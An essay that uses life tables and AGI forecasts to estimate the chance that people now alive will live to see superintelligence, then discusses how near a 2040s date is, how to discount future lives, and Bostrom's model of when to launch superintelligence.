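At 2023 death rates, an American man who is 60 in 2026 has a 46% chance of being alive in 2050, and an American woman has a 58% chance. For Americans who are 20 in 2026, the chances are 95% for men and 98% for women. Worldwide, about 79% of the people alive in 2026 should live to see 2050. A person's chance of living to see superintelligence can differ from these figures because it also depends on the forecast probability of its arrival in earlier and later years.

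### Why life expectancy at birth is the wrong figure

Americans who turn 65 in 2026 can expect to live another 20.5 years on average, until 2046, according to *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026). People often estimate how long they have left by subtracting their age from their country's life expectancy at birth, which gives an earlier date. In the same paper, life expectancy at birth is 70.3 years for 1961, when these Americans were born, and 78.9 for 2026, so this method would put their deaths in 2031 or at the end of 2039.

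Life expectancy at birth underestimates how long a 65-year-old can expect to live, because it includes people who die younger. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, 21% of men and 13% of women die before 65. The error is most obvious at high ages. A man of 80 has already outlived the male life expectancy at birth of 75.8 years, yet he will live another 8.5 years on average.

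Life expectancy is also an average, and early deaths pull it below the age that half the population reaches. Half the men in the same table live past 80. Calculating a person's chance of being alive in a particular year requires the table itself.

### Period and cohort tables

A life table lists the probability of dying within a year at each age and uses those probabilities to calculate how many of 100,000 newborns would survive to each birthday. A period table uses death rates from a single year. A cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses the rates for each year they live through, with projected rates for future years.

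A period life table assumes that people will face one year's death rates all their lives. On that basis, American life expectancy at birth fell from 78.7 years in 2019 to 76.3 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On the cohort basis, Bye and colleagues estimate a life expectancy of 83.9 years for babies born in 2021, slightly higher than for those born in 2019.

The UK's Office for National Statistics illustrates the difference with imaginary twins, Chloe and Jack, who are 26 in 2026. At 2026 death rates, Chloe would live another 58.0 years on average and Jack another 54.3. The cohort figures are higher, at 62.6 and 59.2 years, because the statisticians expect death rates to keep falling, eventually by 1.1% a year at ages up to 90. After 24 years at that pace, the death rate at any of those ages would be 23% lower.

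A cohort table is a better guide to how long a person will live, but more of it is a forecast. The Office for National Statistics also publishes projections in which death rates eventually fall by 0.5% or 1.9% a year. Girls born in 2024 would live to 87.1 on average with the slower improvement and to 94.0 with the faster one. American projections have become less optimistic over the past decade. In 2016, Social Security's actuaries gave a 20-year-old man a 14.2% chance of dying before 67. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) gives a figure of 16.6% for a man who turns 20 in 2026.

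### The chance of reaching each year

The probability of surviving to a later age is the number of people alive at that age divided by the number alive at the present age. In the American period life table, 94,727 of every 100,000 newborn boys reach 40 and 80,314 reach 64. A man who is 40 in 2026 will be 64 in 2050, so his chance of being alive then is 80,314 divided by 94,727, or 85%. The table below gives the results for other ages and years.

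| Age and sex in 2026 | Alive in 2040 | Alive in 2050 | Alive in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 20 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Woman, 20 | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Man, 40 | 94% | 85% | 68% |
| Woman, 40 | 97% | 91% | 79% |
| Man, 60 | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| Woman, 60 | 84% | 58% | 17% |
| Man, 80 | 16% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Woman, 80 | 24% | 0.7% | 0% |

Men who are now 71 or younger have at least an even chance of living to 2040. The cutoff is 58 for 2050 and 47 for 2060. For women, the cutoffs are 73, 62 and 51.

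Moving a forecast ten years later makes little difference to a 20-year-old's chance of living to see the date, but greatly lowers a 60-year-old's. A man who is 60 in 2026 has a 57% chance of living until 2047, the AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI. His chance of living until 2057, the approximate date implied by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's AGI forecast, is 19%. For a woman of 60, the chances are 68% and 29%.

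These percentages are probably a little low because a period table leaves out future improvements in health. Maleh and colleagues use projected death rates instead. They estimate that men who are 20 in 2026 have a 95.4% chance of reaching 2050, compared with 94.7% in the period table. The gap is wider by 2073, when these men would turn 67. In the period table, 23% of them die before that age, compared with 17% in the projection.

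Falling death rates make a larger difference for older people, who are more likely to die before 2050. If American death rates fell by 1.1% a year from 2026, the long-term British assumption, a 60-year-old man's chance of living to 2050 would rise from 46% to about 52%. Ordinary medical progress like this would not help many 80-year-olds live that long.

### The share of the world's population

United Nations population projections are enough to estimate what share of the people now alive worldwide will live to a given year, without a life table. For example, everyone aged 24 or older in mid-2050 was already alive in mid-2026, so dividing their projected number by the 2026 population gives the share for 2050. Migration doesn't affect the result because the calculation covers the whole world.

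Population projections imply that about 79% of the people alive in 2026 will still be alive in 2050, when they will be about 24 or older. The UN's central projection for 2050 is 9.66 billion people (Visic, *Population Projections by Country to 2100*), of whom 3.25 billion will be under 25 (Liu, 2024, *How many children under 5 worldwide?*). That leaves 6.41 billion aged 25 or over. Adding around 130 million 24-year-olds, a fifth of the roughly 640 million people aged 20 to 24, gives 6.54 billion, out of a 2026 population of 8.30 billion (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026).

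The UN projection implies that about 1.8 billion people now alive will die before the middle of 2050. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, which would come to 1.5 billion over 24 years. The UN figure is higher because the people alive today will be getting older.

The UN gives a 95% probability that the population in 2050 will be between 9.42 and 9.90 billion. Much of the uncertainty concerns children not yet born, who don't count in this calculation. Even if all of it concerned people already alive, the share of them who survive to 2050 would stay between about 76% and 82%.

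The same method requires the projected number of people aged 14 or over in 2040 and 34 or over in 2060. We can approximate the results by applying 2023 American death rates to the world's present age groups, as listed in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. This gives 79% of people now alive living to 2050, almost exactly the UN's figure. Two errors seem to cancel out, because many countries have higher death rates than the United States but the UN expects those rates to fall. By the same approximation, about 90% of people now alive will live to 2040 and about two-thirds to 2060.

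At American death rates, about 95% of people worldwide who are now under 40 would live to see 2050, compared with 54% of those 40 or older and 11% of those 65 or older. The share for all ages is high because half the world's population is under about 31.

### High and low mortality

A country's death rates and the age of its population can have opposite effects on the share of its people who will live to 2050. In Japan, 30% of people are 65 or older, and half the population is over 50. In Nigeria, only 3% are 65 or older, and half the population is under about 18. If both countries had American death rates, deaths among people who are now 65 or older would reduce Japan's present population by about 27% by 2050, and Nigeria's by less than 3%. Nigeria's actual death rates are much higher than Japan's, so a 60-year-old Nigerian is less likely to live to 2050 than a Japanese person of the same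 age. But Nigerians as a whole may well be more likely to live to 2050 than Japanese people, because so many Nigerians are children.

Doubling the death rate at every age squares a person's chance of survival. An American man of 40 has an 85% chance of living to 2050. In a country with death rates twice as high at every age, a man of the same age would have a 72% chance (85% of 85%). If the rates were half as high, he would have a 92% chance.

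| Man's age in 2026 | Half the American death rates | American death rates | Twice the American death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 40 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 60 | 68% | 46% | 21% |

Most 20-year-old men would live to 2050 in all three cases. For 60-year-old men, the chance ranges from about one in five to two in three, depending on death rates.

Life expectancy also differs between rich countries. At 26, Jack, the British twin, can expect to live three years longer than an American man of the same age in the 2023 table, and Chloe can expect to live two years longer than an American woman.

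### Replacing the date with a curve

The calculations so far have treated each date as certain, but a forecast gives AGI some chance of arriving in every year. We can find a person's chance of living to see it by dividing the future into periods, multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the person's average chance of being alive during it, and adding the results.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, can serve as a late-arrival curve. The next table combines its quartiles with the American period life table and treats arrival as equally likely at any time within each period.

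| Period | Chance of AGI | Man of 40 alive | Adds | Man of 70 alive | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 25% | 98% | 24.4% | 82% | 20.4% |
| 2039–2050 | 25% | 90% | 22.6% | 34% | 8.4% |
| 2050–2065 | 25% | 72% | 18.1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2065–2100 | 25% | 15% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 69% | | 29% |

Using the curve instead of a fixed date of 2050 raises the older man's chance of living to see AGI and lowers the younger man's. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2050, the 70-year-old would have a 12% chance of seeing it, which is his chance of reaching 94. With the curve, he has a 29% chance, because AGI might come while he is still in his seventies. The 40-year-old's chance falls from 85% to 69%, because AGI might also come after his death.

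For older people, the early part of a forecast therefore matters more than its median. More than two-thirds of the 70-year-old's total comes from the first period. If the panel had put its median at 2060 instead of 2050 but still given a 25% chance by 2039, his total would fall only from 29% to about 25%.

Multiplying both totals by 80%, the panel's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives this century, lowers them to 55% for the 40-year-old man and 24% for the 70-year-old.

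The Metaculus forecast for AGI is an early one, with a median of November 2030 and quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. It gives no dates for the last quarter of the probability. If that quarter is spread evenly up to 2100, which treats AGI as certain by then, the man of 40 has an 85% chance of living to see AGI and the man of 70 has a 69% chance. If it instead represents AGI never arriving, the chances are 74% and 67%.

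Under the early forecast, a 70-year-old man has a 69% chance of living to see superintelligence, higher than the 55% chance a 40-year-old man has under the late forecast. The disagreement between the two groups of forecasters therefore affects these chances more than a 30-year difference in age does.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Both curves give dates for AGI, so a person must also live through the takeoff to see superintelligence. The table below shows the chance of living to see AGI, and of living to see superintelligence if it comes exactly two or 24 years later. Two years is close to the Metaculus median, and 24 years is close to the interval implied by the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The late curve includes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

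| Person | Forecast | AGI | Superintelligence 2 years later | Superintelligence 24 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 40 | Early | 85% | 84% | 62% |
| Man of 40 | Late | 55% | 53% | 26% |
| Man of 70 | Early | 69% | 64% | 3% |
| Man of 70 | Late | 24% | 20% | Under 1% |

Women's chances of seeing AGI are two to four percentage points higher than men's. A 40-year-old woman has an 87% chance under the early forecast and a 59% chance under the late one. For a 70-year-old woman, the chances are 72% and 27%.

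A two-year takeoff hardly changes the figures for either man. With a 24-year takeoff, the man of 70 would almost certainly die before superintelligence arrived, even if AGI came in 2030, when he would be 74. The length of the takeoff therefore matters as much to him as the date of AGI. The man of 40 would still have a better than even chance of living to see superintelligence under the early forecast.

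All these figures use a period life table, so they leave out ordinary medical progress. Including it would raise them somewhat, especially those that depend on people surviving into their eighties or nineties.

### Medical advances and catastrophes

The calculation also assumes that AI won't affect how long people live before superintelligence arrives, but AI well short of superintelligence might speed up medical research. If new treatments halved American death rates at every age from 2035 onward, a man who is 60 in 2026 would have a 63% chance of living to 2050, instead of 46%.

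Official projections include no sudden rise in life expectancy. Bye and colleagues project that American period life expectancy at birth will be 85.3 years in 2100. That is almost the same as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for slow AI progress and about ten years below its forecast for rapid progress.

Bostrom considers a much larger change after superintelligence, in which medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average, because with a constant yearly risk the average time until death is one divided by that risk. It is far less certain that medicine could hold the risk constant than that this arithmetic is right. If it could, someone who died a year before superintelligence might miss many centuries of life, a possibility that life tables don't include.

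Bostrom compares this 1,400-year figure with an average of 40 years of remaining life for people now alive. To get 40, he subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73 and rounds down. This method underestimates how long a 65-year-old has left, and it probably gives too low a number here too. The error hardly affects his comparison, because 40 and 50 years are both far less than 1,400.

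Advanced AI could also shorten lives. Häggström, who is 58, writes that the race toward superintelligence affects his prospects of reaching 65. According to the period table, an average American man his age has a 92% chance of doing so, but the table reflects only the risks people faced in 2023. A disaster caused by weaker AI would reduce people's chances of living to see superintelligence. People killed by superintelligence itself would have lived to see it, so a high chance of seeing it does not imply a high chance of benefiting from it.

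### Differences in health and income

Someone who is alive in 2050 may be in poor health. Maleh and colleagues calculate that a man who turns 20 in 2026 and stays insured has an 83% chance of reaching 67, but only a 66% chance of reaching it without ever qualifying for disability benefits. For a woman, the chances are 90% and 71%.

Life expectancy also differs widely between richer and poorer areas of the same country. In England in 2022–24, male life expectancy at birth was 73.2 years in the most deprived tenth of areas and 83.6 in the least deprived tenth, according to the King's Fund, an English health charity. That gap of 10.4 years was up from 9.2 in 2013–15. For women the gap was 8.1 years. The gap in years of good health was about twice as large, with men averaging 49.8 healthy years in the most deprived areas and 69.2 in the least deprived.

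These figures are measured from birth, so they can't be subtracted from anyone's present age. The American table gives a rough idea of how much such differences matter. If one man of 60 has the death rates of an average man five years older, and another has those of an average man five years younger, their chances of being alive in 2050 are 28% and 60%.

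## Whether a date in the 2040s is near or distant

A child born this year will be 24 in 2050, and a thirty-year mortgage taken out this year will run past 2050. By those measures, the 2040s are close. But most of today's governments will have left office long before then, and nobody knows how a superintelligent machine would work. People who accept the same date can still disagree about whether to act yet, mainly because they disagree about how long the preparations take and whether anybody can usefully start before the technology exists.

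### Arguments for treating it as near

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an email from a superior alien civilization. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity automatically replies that it is out of the office. Hardly anyone would advise waiting until the 2040s to answer such a warning. Counted from 2019, the aliens would arrive between 2049 and 2069, so a date in the 2040s is slightly earlier than theirs.

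Russell's alien comparison is a good reply to people who would ignore the arrival of a superior intelligence because it is a few decades away. It matches the evidence less well, because the aliens exist and have announced their plans, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. People would also be building the machines themselves, so they could delay them or decide not to build them. This gives them more reason to start early, because they can affect what arrives as well as prepare for it.

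80,000 Hours makes a similar point about uncertainty with the example of an airplane. If 30% of experts thought your plane would explode and 70% thought it wouldn't, you would not ignore the danger just because they disagreed. But a passenger can easily take another flight, while stopping AI development would be expensive and delay its benefits. The example therefore supports taking precautions but doesn't show how much to spend on them.

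A date in the 2040s also used to sound early. In *Rising Tide*, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) wrote that "long" timelines to advanced AI had become "crazy short". The philosopher Toby Ord summarizes her argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparing was premature. Many people in the second group now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the same range the first group gave before ChatGPT.

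Toner's point shows that some people have changed their forecasts without changing their conclusion. Someone who said in 2015 that preparation should begin once AI was 20 years away, and who now expects it in 2045, needs a new reason to wait. But the point doesn't prove that 2045 is near, and the old short timelines may have been a poor reason to act.

### Laws, railways and pensions

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. International agreements can take much longer. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

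Infrastructure projects and pension reforms have longer lead times than most laws. Parliament approved London's Crossrail railway in 2008, and the first passengers rode it in 2022. In 1983, the US Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, but the gradual phase-in will finish only in 2027, when people born in 1960 turn 67. A pension reform passed today with the same timetable would take full effect in 2070.

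Research fields also grow slowly. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it, and for people to read it.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. However, the vaccine makers used methods that researchers had spent decades developing. This suggests that a society can respond quickly if it has already done the slow work.

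A long lead time is a reason to start early only if people know what to work on. Twenty years is a short time to build the right institutions, and people who start without knowing what is needed have enough time to build the wrong ones.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng added in his *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

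Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars depends on a very late date. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined that such overpopulation might be a serious problem "hundreds of years from now". He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did. Sentience is a different milestone from superintelligence, but he clearly had a distant future in mind. For someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s, the comparison loses what makes it persuasive.

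A Martian colony would fill up over generations, and its residents could count the population each year and respond. But AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a few years, as many forecasters expect, which would leave little time to respond after the first clear signs.

Ng's second claim does not depend on the date. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes an interview in which he said of the Martian problem that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Early work on AI safety could likewise be wasted if researchers prepare for the wrong kind of machine. For example, most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey did not pick neural networks as a main route to human-level AI, and safety research designed for another route might have been little use for today's systems.

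Ord gives an example that partly supports Ng. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says earlier thinkers would have been amazed that AI systems reason in human language, which lets researchers read much of their reasoning. Nobody could have built a safety plan around this in advance. But now that it exists, researchers have to decide whether to preserve it, and Ord thinks giving it up for a modest gain in efficiency would be a terrible trade.

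*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies to people who dismiss superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. This shows that a danger can be real before anyone understands it, but not that people can prepare for it. Quarantine is some evidence that they can. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate arriving travelers in 1377, five centuries before anyone discovered a virus. Quarantine worked without a theory of infection because people only had to notice that travelers brought disease. Some precautions against AI are similarly general, such as outside testing and the ability to shut a system down.

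Ng's third argument was that fears of evil AI were leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", when the loss of jobs was the real problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends the comparison to poverty, global health and climate change. If the arguments for an AI catastrophe are weaker than many people think, money spent on preventing one could do more good elsewhere.

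Whether the money is better spent elsewhere depends more on the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it than on the date. Ord calculates that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Suppose a health program can save one life for every $5,000, or 200,000 lives for a billion dollars. To save as many lives in expectation, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to remove one four-hundredth of that 1% risk. No one has a measurement to show whether this is easy, as a supporter will think, or impossible, as a skeptic will. The health program's results are much easier to check, which is a good reason to prefer it if the estimates for AI safety are little better than guesses.

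A government office that can test AI systems and investigate accidents would help with discrimination and fraud now and with more dangerous systems later. Skeptics and worried researchers could both support it, although they would still disagree about funding research that is useful only if superintelligence arrives.

### The chance of an early date

If the median date for AGI is 2050, it has a 50% chance of arriving by then and could arrive much earlier or later. The simplest model assumes that AGI, if it has not already arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any given year. For the chance to reach 50% in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, the rate must be the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 24, or about 2.9% a year. The chance that AGI has arrived is then 11% by 2030 and 25% by 2036, and it does not reach 75% until 2074.

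On this assumption, the median stays the same number of years away as time passes. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, the yearly chance is still 2.9%, and the forecaster must move the median to 2060. A person who planned to start preparing when the median was ten years away would never start, unless new evidence raised the yearly chance.

Few forecasters believe that the chance is constant. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave 2039 as its 25% date, three years later than on the constant-chance curve, and even that date assumes AGI arrives this century. The curve is still useful for comparing a forecast with a lead time. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives before someone finishes a project started in 2026.

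| Project | Time needed | Chance AGI comes first, median 2050 | Chance AGI comes first, median 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law like the EU's AI Act | 3¼ years | 9% | 22% |
| A book that has a real effect | 5 years | 13% | 32% |
| A railway like Crossrail | 14 years | 33% | 66% |
| A pension reform like that of 1983 | 44 years | 72% | 97% |

If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, there is a one-in-three chance that AGI would arrive before the railway opens. The railway could still be worth building, since people may need trains afterward. But a safety law is useful mainly if it takes effect before AGI arrives, so even a 9% chance that it comes too late matters.

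Ord thinks a single date misleads planners because people hear "four years" as "between three and five years". His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He compares a government that picks whichever date it prefers within such a range to a mayor who is told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet.

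Ord also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. He expects it to last until AI is already changing the world, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible. This may be too pessimistic, since forecasters could learn a good deal from the next few years of AI research. But if better forecasts show that only five years are left, they would come too late for projects that need ten.

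### Discounting money and discounting lives

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3%, each year's delay divides the weight by 1.03, so a dollar received in 24 years counts for 49 cents today. The last column of the table averages the weight over all the dates on the constant-chance curve, because AGI could come earlier or later than 2050.

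| Yearly discount rate | Weight of an event in 2050 | Average weight on the constant-chance curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 3% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Even at a discount rate of 5% a year, a danger that would justify spending $100 million if it were due today would still justify spending $31 million if it were due in 2050. Using the whole curve instead of 2050 alone raises this to $37 million, because early dates lose little weight. Discounting can therefore justify a smaller effort, but it would justify none only if a disaster in 2050 were fairly minor.

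Discounting money makes sense because money can be invested. A government that expects a $1 billion bill in 2050 can cover it by investing about $490 million now at 3%. It can't invest lives this way, and if it applied the 3% rate to deaths, it would rather prevent one death today than two in 2050. Someone who would die in 2050 at the age of 60 is already 36, and it is hard to see why their death should matter half as much because of its date.

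There are better reasons to spend less now on saving future lives. A program aimed at 2050 may fail because the world has changed, and a government might save more people by investing the money and spending it later. The first reason is about probability and the second about cost, so a planner can accept both without deciding that later lives are worth less. But investing helps only if the money can still buy what is needed later, and no government can buy ten years of safety research in 2049 for use in 2050.

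### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

People usually think a later date for superintelligence is safer. Bostrom argues that it also has a large downside, because people now alive will die while they wait. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary aging and disease.

His simplest calculation counts only people already alive. It uses his averages for remaining life, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well, and assumes everyone dies at once if it goes badly. Building superintelligence then raises life expectancy if the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If success raised average remaining life to only 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

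Bostrom stresses that a choice between now and never is too simple, since safety research could reduce the risk during a delay. His next model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before launch and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. The people who die that year would have had only about an even chance of benefiting from the launch, so the loss is a little over one point and waiting is worthwhile.

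Each further year of research removes less risk, because it removes a tenth of what remains. The gain from waiting another year equals the loss when the risk has fallen to about 19%, after 9.4 years. The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of research, with no discounting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
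|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting for it isn't worthwhile.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, centuries of extra life are worth little more today than a few decades, so superintelligence is worth about 1.8 times an ordinary remaining life instead of 35 times. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the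 improvement.

The assumption that one person in 40 dies each year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. In a world of 8.3 billion people, it implies 207 million deaths in the first year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million. Most people now alive will die much later, when they are old. If the calculation instead uses the estimate that 90% of them will live to 2040 and 79% to 2050, the best wait for a 50% risk and a 10% rate of research rises from 9.4 years to roughly 16.

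In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, AGI becomes available in 20 years, close to the dates in the 2040s. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of it a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is 11 months. But if people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best to launch it 1.3 years from now, so a date in the 2040s is much too late for the people counted in this model.

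### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations out of the paper, though they matter a great deal in his earlier work. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he once estimated that humanity could support more than 10²³ lives by spreading through space. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress.

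Counting future people makes the best launch date much later. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, that the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and that something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity in any year. The only drawback of waiting is then that 0.1% yearly risk, and the best wait is about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept more. This is worrying because the people who decide when to launch may also be thinking of their own lives.

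Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk figure in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 50% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of half the population. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could have children.

Häggström objects that people care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. He cares about future generations, for example, which the calculation leaves out. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

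Some readers on the forum LessWrong made the related complaint that governments already care about people not yet born, as their plans for nuclear waste and the climate show. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on the present population, and leave later generations with large debts. He thinks the interests of existing people are only one part of a reasonable view, but that it is useful to work out what follows from that part alone. This is a fair defense of the exercise, but it means that his dates are not recommendations.

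Bostrom says no particular policy follows, partly because real pauses may go wrong. A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Development could also move to less careful companies or countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out another difficulty. A laboratory that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so it does not simply continue on its old path a few months later.

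That paper also counts a drawback of delay unrelated to aging, the danger from the AI systems a laboratory already has. This danger shrinks during a pause as researchers learn more. If it falls by 10% a month, a twelve-month pause adds about as much danger as seven months at the starting level. The pause is worthwhile if what researchers learn reduces the danger of the rest of development by more than the pause adds.

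### A person, a government and a research funder

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, who lose less by waiting for a safer launch. He adds that an old person might still prefer a delay for the sake of a grandchild.

A 27-year-old planning to retire at 67 would be taking a risk by relying on AGI to make saving unnecessary. On the constant-chance curve with a median of 2050, there is a 31% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2066. Even if it has, nobody knows whether savings will matter more or less afterward. The same curve gives a 13% chance that AGI will arrive during a five-year doctorate. That is a reason to choose the subject carefully, but a weak reason not to start.

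A government has to plan for people of all ages and can't choose just one date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that it plan for several possible futures and decide in advance what evidence would make it change its plans. They suggest, for example, that a government should reconsider plans based on a late date if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. Changes to employment policy can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable.

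Such triggers work only if governments can respond faster than the technology advances. A government that waits for the signal and then takes more than three years to pass a law could miss the period when the law was most needed. It can train inspectors and draft emergency powers beforehand, since these steps are slow, and delay expensive measures until it sees the signal. It has less reason to redesign its pension system around one forecast, since the reform would take decades and the forecast may change next year.

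A research funder can support projects suited to several possible AI arrival dates at once. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord estimates that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. If the project would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick one, it is still the better choice after losing half its value. He thinks people working on AI safety give too little weight to such projects, although governments give too little weight to early dates.

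A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of this but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. Early arrival would be more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less. This is a good argument for giving early dates more than their share of the money, though not all of it. If every researcher prepares for 2030 and AI arrives in 2048, nobody will have spent the extra years on the work that needed them. It is reasonable for an individual researcher to prepare for only one of those dates, as long as the funder pays someone else to prepare for the other.
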